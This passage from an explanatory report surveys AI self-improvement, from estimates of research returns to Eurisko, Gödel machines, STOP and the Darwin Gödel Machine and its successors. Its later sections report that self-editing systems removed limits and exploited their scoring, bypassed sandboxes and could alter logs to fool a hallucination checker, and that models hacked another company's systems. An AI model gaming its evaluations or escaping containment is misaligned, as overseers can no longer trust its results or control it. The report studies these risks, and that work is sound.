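The tenfold estimate puts r, the return to research, above 1 only if research effort has no more than tripled each year. If effort has grown faster, as the jump in OpenAI's use of coding models suggests, r falls again. The paper's calculation is best read as giving a plausible range for r, from about 0.3 to a little above 1, with the most straightforward inputs giving about 0.6.

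### Signs that it is strengthening

The main reply to this estimate comes from Cunningham and colleagues themselves, who expect the middle number to rise as models improve. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The 9% figure is also an average over about a year and a half. If the value of each point on the index rose steadily from 3% to 15% over that period, the average would still be 9%, but the latest models would already be at the threshold.

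There is some evidence of such a rise. In an Anthropic test comparing researchers' and models' decisions during AI research, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Choosing what to try next is one of the tasks that people would otherwise still have to do. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In a METR study from August 2025, before most of these results, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing (computing multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave a median of 8%.

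A shortage of computing power may hold back the software loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of models. A million AI researchers would still have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be worthwhile. In an extreme case, a model's ability equals the computing T multiplied by either T or the quality of the algorithms A, whichever is smaller. If T is fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 20 adds nothing until the much slower hardware loop supplies more chips.

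Progress could also be uneven. AI is best at improving things that a program can score quickly, such as kernels, and worse at work that takes months to judge, such as a new type of model. Cunningham and colleagues show that this could produce a growth spurt that ends once the easy parts have improved. Suppose training consists of two steps that take 50 days each, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times faster reduces the total from 100 days to 55, but making it another ten times faster saves only 4.5 more days.

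Safety problems can also slow the loop. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI's September update on automating research also mentioned a pause in some of its training after its models hacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Such a pause delays the next gain but doesn't change its size.

Companies could settle much of the disagreement with data they already have or could collect. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish what they spend on people, experiments and running AI researchers, and to test how much a better model speeds up research by giving it to randomly chosen teams. Such a trial would measure the speedup directly, without relying on engineers' guesses about their own productivity.

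## Programs that rewrite their own code

A program can also try to improve itself by editing its own code, without needing a new chip or training run. Researchers have attempted this since the 1970s, and one of the first such programs worked on chip design. Recent ones are built around language models whose weights stay fixed while the surrounding code changes. Their test scores have gone up a lot, but it is harder to tell whether they have become better at finding further improvements.

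### Eurisko and the upside-down flip-flop

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived Eurisko in 1976 as the successor to a program called AM. AM started with about 100 concepts from set theory and 200 heuristics for proposing new concepts. One heuristic was to give a function the same input twice, which turns multiplication into squaring and addition into doubling. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown wrote that AM was eventually limited by its inability to discover new heuristics for the new fields it reached. Its old heuristics couldn't keep it away from useless ideas such as numbers that are both odd and even.

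Eurisko could therefore study and change its own heuristics. One heuristic was to look for more specialised versions of anything that was sometimes useful but sometimes just took up a lot of time. That description also fitted the heuristic, so Eurisko applied the heuristic to itself and produced several narrower ones, at least one of which was useful.

In July 1981, Lenat began using Eurisko to invent three-dimensional circuit elements. The following year, Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons described three experiments in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*. In the first, Eurisko quickly rediscovered standard devices such as the MOSFET, the most common type of transistor. This didn't surprise the team, because they had given it a design language in which those devices could be described in short phrases.

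In the second experiment, Eurisko built devices by stacking tiles of metal, insulator and silicon at random. After thousands of hours of computing, the team gave the share of good devices as below one in a billion, but later in the same article gave it as one in 10,000. They can't have reached the lower figure by counting, because a billion devices at 0.9 seconds each would have taken 250,000 hours.

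In the third experiment, about 100 heuristics guided the choice of tiles. Each device now took 30 seconds, but one in ten was valuable. If the unguided rate was one in 10,000, the time per valuable device fell from two and a half hours to five minutes. Six of the first twelve devices were exceptionally valuable, and all six came from a heuristic that makes structures more symmetric. Applied to a switch with a metal tile above its channel, the heuristic added a second metal tile below, so that either tile could turn the switch on. Another of its devices computes two logical functions at once with only seven tiles, and Gibbons built it in his laboratory in April 1982.

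The third experiment shows the value of good heuristics, but it is weaker evidence of self-improvement. The symmetry heuristic came from Eurisko's earlier work in other fields, and Lenat and colleagues don't say whether a person or the program wrote it.

Stronger evidence comes from the war game Traveller, where Eurisko became better at improving fleets of spaceships, though only in that game. Players design a fleet on a fixed budget, and Eurisko's fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. While testing fleets in a simulator, Eurisko found that the best value for almost every design parameter was nearly, but not quite, the most extreme one allowed. It turned this into a heuristic, which sped up its later searches. When the organisers of a regional tournament announced a dozen rule changes a couple of days beforehand, Eurisko used its design heuristics to produce a new winning fleet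 in time.

People also contributed to these wins. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand for the game and looked through the program's ideas each morning to reward any it had undervalued. One was a tiny ship that no opponent could hit, which the team made sure to include in the final fleet. According to George Johnson, who wrote about the project, every concept had a label recording its creator. At first the labels all named Lenat, but over time more and more named a heuristic.

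Eurisko could also edit the code that chose its tasks. Lenat wrote in *EURISKO* (1983) that this "has always resulted in bugs", which he attributed partly to the program's limited knowledge of programming. One of its edits to its own code also produced a false discovery. During the random search, Eurisko reported a very compact flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. The team rebuilt the design with bathroom tiles and saw that it couldn't work as drawn. While trying to improve itself, Eurisko had broken the check for the edge of the grid, so the simulation it used to evaluate designs joined the right edge to the left one, upside down. The circuit would have worked only on a strip with a half twist.

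Lenat's main conclusion was that small changes to code are more often useful when the language suits what the code describes. AM's concepts were short pieces of code in Lisp, a programming language that suits mathematics, so a small random change often gave another meaningful concept. Heuristics in Lisp were long, and small changes nearly always ruined them. Lenat therefore split each heuristic into dozens of separate fields for its conditions, actions and other properties. This raised the share of useful changes, though most of the successful ones altered when a heuristic applied rather than what it did.

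The approach was not widely adopted. Haase wrote in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM's promise "was not borne out" and that no automated super-mathematicians had followed. Lenat moved on to Cyc, a huge collection of knowledge, partly because he was frustrated by how much he had to enter by hand for Eurisko.

### Proof before every change

Eurisko could install harmful changes because it had no reliable way to detect them. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a theoretical design, the Gödel machine, that would rule this out by requiring a proof before every rewrite.

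Schmidhuber's later overview of AI, *2006* (2007), explains the steps. Programmers first give the machine axioms, which are statements it may take as true. These describe its hardware, its starting code, what is known about its surroundings, and its goal, such as the largest possible total reward in the future. A part of the program called the proof searcher then works through pairs of a possible rewrite and a possible proof that the rewrite helps. When a proof is valid, the machine installs the rewrite, even one that replaces the proof searcher.

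The proof also has to show that making this rewrite now is better than continuing to search for a different one. The machine therefore can't get stuck at a mediocre solution the way the toy chip layout did when the search accepted only improvements.

A few changes would be easy to prove beneficial. If a packing program checks twice whether a parcel fits in a crate, a short proof could show that removing the second check saves time without changing the result. But if a coding agent gets a new tool for running tests, the benefit depends on how a language model with billions of weights responds to the tool, and no practical proof covers that. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that a testing tool made for one setup may confuse the agent in another. For most changes, they consider it impossible in practice to prove an overall benefit.

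Proofs about physical systems also depend on how accurately the axioms describe the physics. If an engine controller used slightly wrong axioms about combustion to prove that a new injection rule saves fuel, the proof might not hold for the real engine. Chip designers do prove that two circuits behave identically, but this is much narrower than proving that a change will improve results across all future work.

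*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a workable version of the idea was not possible until powerful language-model agents appeared. These agents rely on tests instead of proofs.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Language models also solve much of Lenat's problem with random changes, because they can write meaningful variations of ordinary code. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, used this ability in a very short loop. They began with an "improver", a program that takes some code and a scoring function, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own code to improve:

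```
score(improver):
    for each practice task:
        run the improver on the task's starting program
        measure how good the resulting program is
    return the average

improver = a simple one written by people
repeat a fixed number of times:
    improver = improver(score, the improver's own code)
return improver
```

An improver thus gets a high score if it is good at improving other programs. Scoring it takes many model calls. If there are five practice tasks and the improver calls the model 10 times on each, scoring one new version takes 50 calls, and comparing eight versions in a round takes 400.

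With GPT-4 as the language model, average performance on new examples of the practice task rose over the first three rounds. GPT-4's output included old search methods, such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. One improved version kept the three best programs instead of only the best one, and stopped after three rounds without progress.

Zelikman and colleagues then took an improver from the fourth round and tried it on five tasks it had not practised on. The figures are scores in per cent:

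| Task | Starting program | Original improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding true/false values that satisfy a set of conditions | 0 | 21.2 | 75.1 |
| Splitting a network to cut as many links as possible | 0 | 58.7 | 74.2 |
| Working out which hidden bits determine a label | 50.0 | 59.3 | 81.7 |
| A text puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9 | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4 | 20.6 | 22.1 |

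The improver had become better at improving several kinds of program, not just the one it practised on. But it gained least on assigning facilities to locations, the task most like chip placement.

With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, performance got worse from round to round. The loop needs a model that makes more good changes than bad ones, and it can't produce one because the weights never change. For this reason, Zelikman and colleagues say the loop is not full recursive self-improvement. They also warn that an improver that gets better at improving other programs won't necessarily get better at improving its own code.

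### An archive of coding agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the idea to a complete coding agent. The agent starts with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It can change the code around its language model, including its tools, prompts and order of steps, but not the model itself.

The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only the original. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children. As a simplified example, suppose an agent's chance of being picked is proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent that scores 50% and has four children then has a weight of 50/5 = 10, and one that scores 40% and has none has a weight of 40/1 = 40, so the second is four times as likely to be picked.

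The parent agent reads the records of its own test runs, and a language model proposes one new feature. The agent then adds this feature to a copy of its own code. The new agent first tries 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent, and goes on to more tests. Weak agents stay because they may lead to better ones. In the main run, the line that led to the best agent included two versions that scored worse than their parents.

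Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real faults in open-source Python projects, the score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on 50 tasks, but the best agent scored only 30.7% on the full benchmark. Part of the difference probably comes from choosing the best of many agents on a small test, where chance moves a score by about 7 points.

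These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and even then, private coding agents did better on SWE-bench. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues describe the cost of using the models as significant.

Many of the changes were practical, such as letting the agents view a few lines instead of a whole file, or replace a piece of text without rewriting everything around it. The agents also began to make several attempts at a task and have a language model pick the best. Extra attempts take more computing power, so the original and final agents may not have had equal resources per task.

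### Better at coding or better at improving?

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at changing itself, since changing itself is a coding task. This is plausible for a coding agent, though it wouldn't apply to a program that places chip blocks. They tested it indirectly by switching off parts of the system:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
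|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, continues from the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most important for self-improvement. When the original agent made every change, the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 of the 30 points. Ordinary search accounts for most of the gain, and letting improved agents do the editing adds the other 11 points. On Polyglot, search accounts for 14 points and editing by improved agents adds 10. The archive matters even more, since the system barely improved without it.

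A more direct measure of editing skill is the share of new agents that could still edit code, which was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% when the original agent made all the changes. The later agents therefore seem to have been better at changing their code without breaking it.

The evidence for both effects is limited because Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot. Those three runs averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A more direct test would give the original and final agents the same program to improve, with the same budget. If the original agent raised the program's score from 20% to 24% and the final agent raised it to 28%, the final agent would be better at improving programs, regardless of its own coding score.

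Zhang and colleagues also tried the evolved scaffolds with other language models:

| Benchmark | Language model | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the run) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
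| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

They conclude that the improvements carry over from model to model. The SWE-bench results support this, but on Polyglot the other two models gained only about one point. Both already scored above 30% with the original scaffold, so the evolved scaffold may mainly have fixed weaknesses of o3-mini. Changing the benchmark gave similarly mixed results. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the original agent's 20%.

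### Higher scores without better work

A program that edits itself can raise its score in ways that defeat the purpose, and it has more ways to do so than AlphaEvolve, which edits only code that people have marked. Zelikman and colleagues at first put the limits on computing in the improver's prompt, but in later rounds the language model removed them and tried to exploit the scoring. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the scoring function, which the improver couldn't edit. They also measured how often the model's code bypassed a sandbox, a closed environment meant to stop a program from affecting the rest of the computer.

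Zhang and colleagues also tried their system on hallucination, where a language model makes things up. If a checker looks for hallucinations in an agent's records, the agent can improve its score by changing what it records, without hallucinating any less. This is similar to Eurisko's flip-flop, although Eurisko broke its evaluator by accident. Keeping the evaluator and the records outside the editable code prevents the simplest version of the problem, but an agent can still find gaps in the tests.

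In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour. They ran every agent in a sandbox with a time limit and kept a record of all changes.

### The successors

The newer systems differ mainly in what they can edit:

| System | What it can edit | Does that include how it makes changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's scaffold | Partly; the archive and the choice of parents are fixed |
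| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's scaffold | Partly; a separate rule guides the choice of parents |
| Live-SWE-Agent | Its scaffold, mainly its tools, during a task | Partly, through better tools |
| Hyperagents | The agent that does the task and the one that modifies it | Yes |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine is the most relevant to the assumption about coding skill. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which presents another system of this type, credits it with the observation that an agent's current score doesn't always match its potential for further improvement. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore estimates how well an agent's descendants will perform. Suppose agent A scores 45% and its descendants average 42%, while agent B scores 38% and its descendants average 48%. Choosing by current score would favour A, but B is the better starting point. The method chooses agents for their ability to improve,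 though it still measures that ability by their descendants' test scores.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how Live-SWE-Agent changes itself while it works by continuously adapting its tools, and reports that it gets good results at fixing software faults. These results show that it does the task well, but they don't show whether each change makes the next one easier to find.

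Hyperagents goes furthest because it can also change the program that makes the changes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that this type of system has improved performance in several fields. These are again gains on tasks, and showing that the method of improvement got better would require comparing the old and new methods on the same starting program.

Another 2026 system, Metaⁿ, takes the opposite approach. *Dalek* (2026) explains that Metaⁿ keeps the method of improvement fixed, applies it repeatedly to its own output, and stops once the results settle, so its gains level off by design.

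It is less clear whether the others level off. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the version with a fixed editor soon stopped improving much, while the full system was still improving late in its 80 rounds. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would bring further gains, and note that the underlying language model limits what any scaffold can do.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proposes that gains level off if the set of changes an agent can reach stays the same, and can keep accelerating only if that set grows. For example, an agent that can think of only 20 useful changes to its scaffold will run out of them, but one of those changes might be a tool that makes 10 new ones possible. The paper finds that AI coding does level off at present, both on a benchmark and in production. However, human programmers levelled off in the same way before they had AI tools, so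 the data can't establish that a fixed set of changes is the cause. The paper suggests an experiment that varies only the scaffold, not the model.

Even the gains on tasks may not require self-modification. *Dalek* cites a comparison between systems that rewrote their own scaffolds and simple methods that use more computing on each task, with the same feedback and total computing budget for both. The self-rewriting systems did not consistently do better, and their improvements carried over to new tasks only to a limited extent. Gideoni and colleagues found much the same when they compared evolutionary code search with plain sampling.

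### What an engineering firm would gain and lose

The best-documented production systems for chips, storage and scheduling don't rewrite their own code, since engineers decide when it changes. Zhang and colleagues say they did not deploy any of their evolved agents in real software development. Of the newer projects, *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* is the closest to engineering optimisation. It evolves optimisers that can learn.

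A chip company could still benefit from an agent that rewrites its own scaffold. The agent might add code to extract the few important lines from a long timing report, or to run a quick check before a slow one. Engineers otherwise have to build such features themselves, as Verkor's did when they rebuilt the scaffold of their chip-design agent. If the new scaffold also worked with other language models, as one did on SWE-bench, the company could keep the gain when it changed models.

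Evaluation would take the most time. Suppose the company tests each agent by having it take circuits through a complete design flow, with one 12-hour run per circuit. If it makes 80 agents, gives each of them 10 test circuits, and gives the half that still work another 50, it needs 2,800 runs. With 20 runs at a time, this takes 70 days. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) tries to avoid such delays by examining changes to the scaffold's code before running any benchmark. This can show how a change works but, according to the paper, doesn't establish whether the agent has become more capable.

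The company would also lose some control because, as with engine controllers, a system that keeps changing is harder to test and debug. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* raises the same concern about AI safety tests. Companies schedule these tests around the training of new models, so changes to a scaffold between tests go unchecked.

A company can avoid most of these problems by letting the agent rewrite itself only in a sandbox, with the simulator and the tests out of its reach. Engineers can then pick the best version, test it on circuits the search never used, and release it as a tool that no longer rewrites itself. To check whether the rewriting was worth the money, they can also spend the same amount on extra attempts by the original agent.
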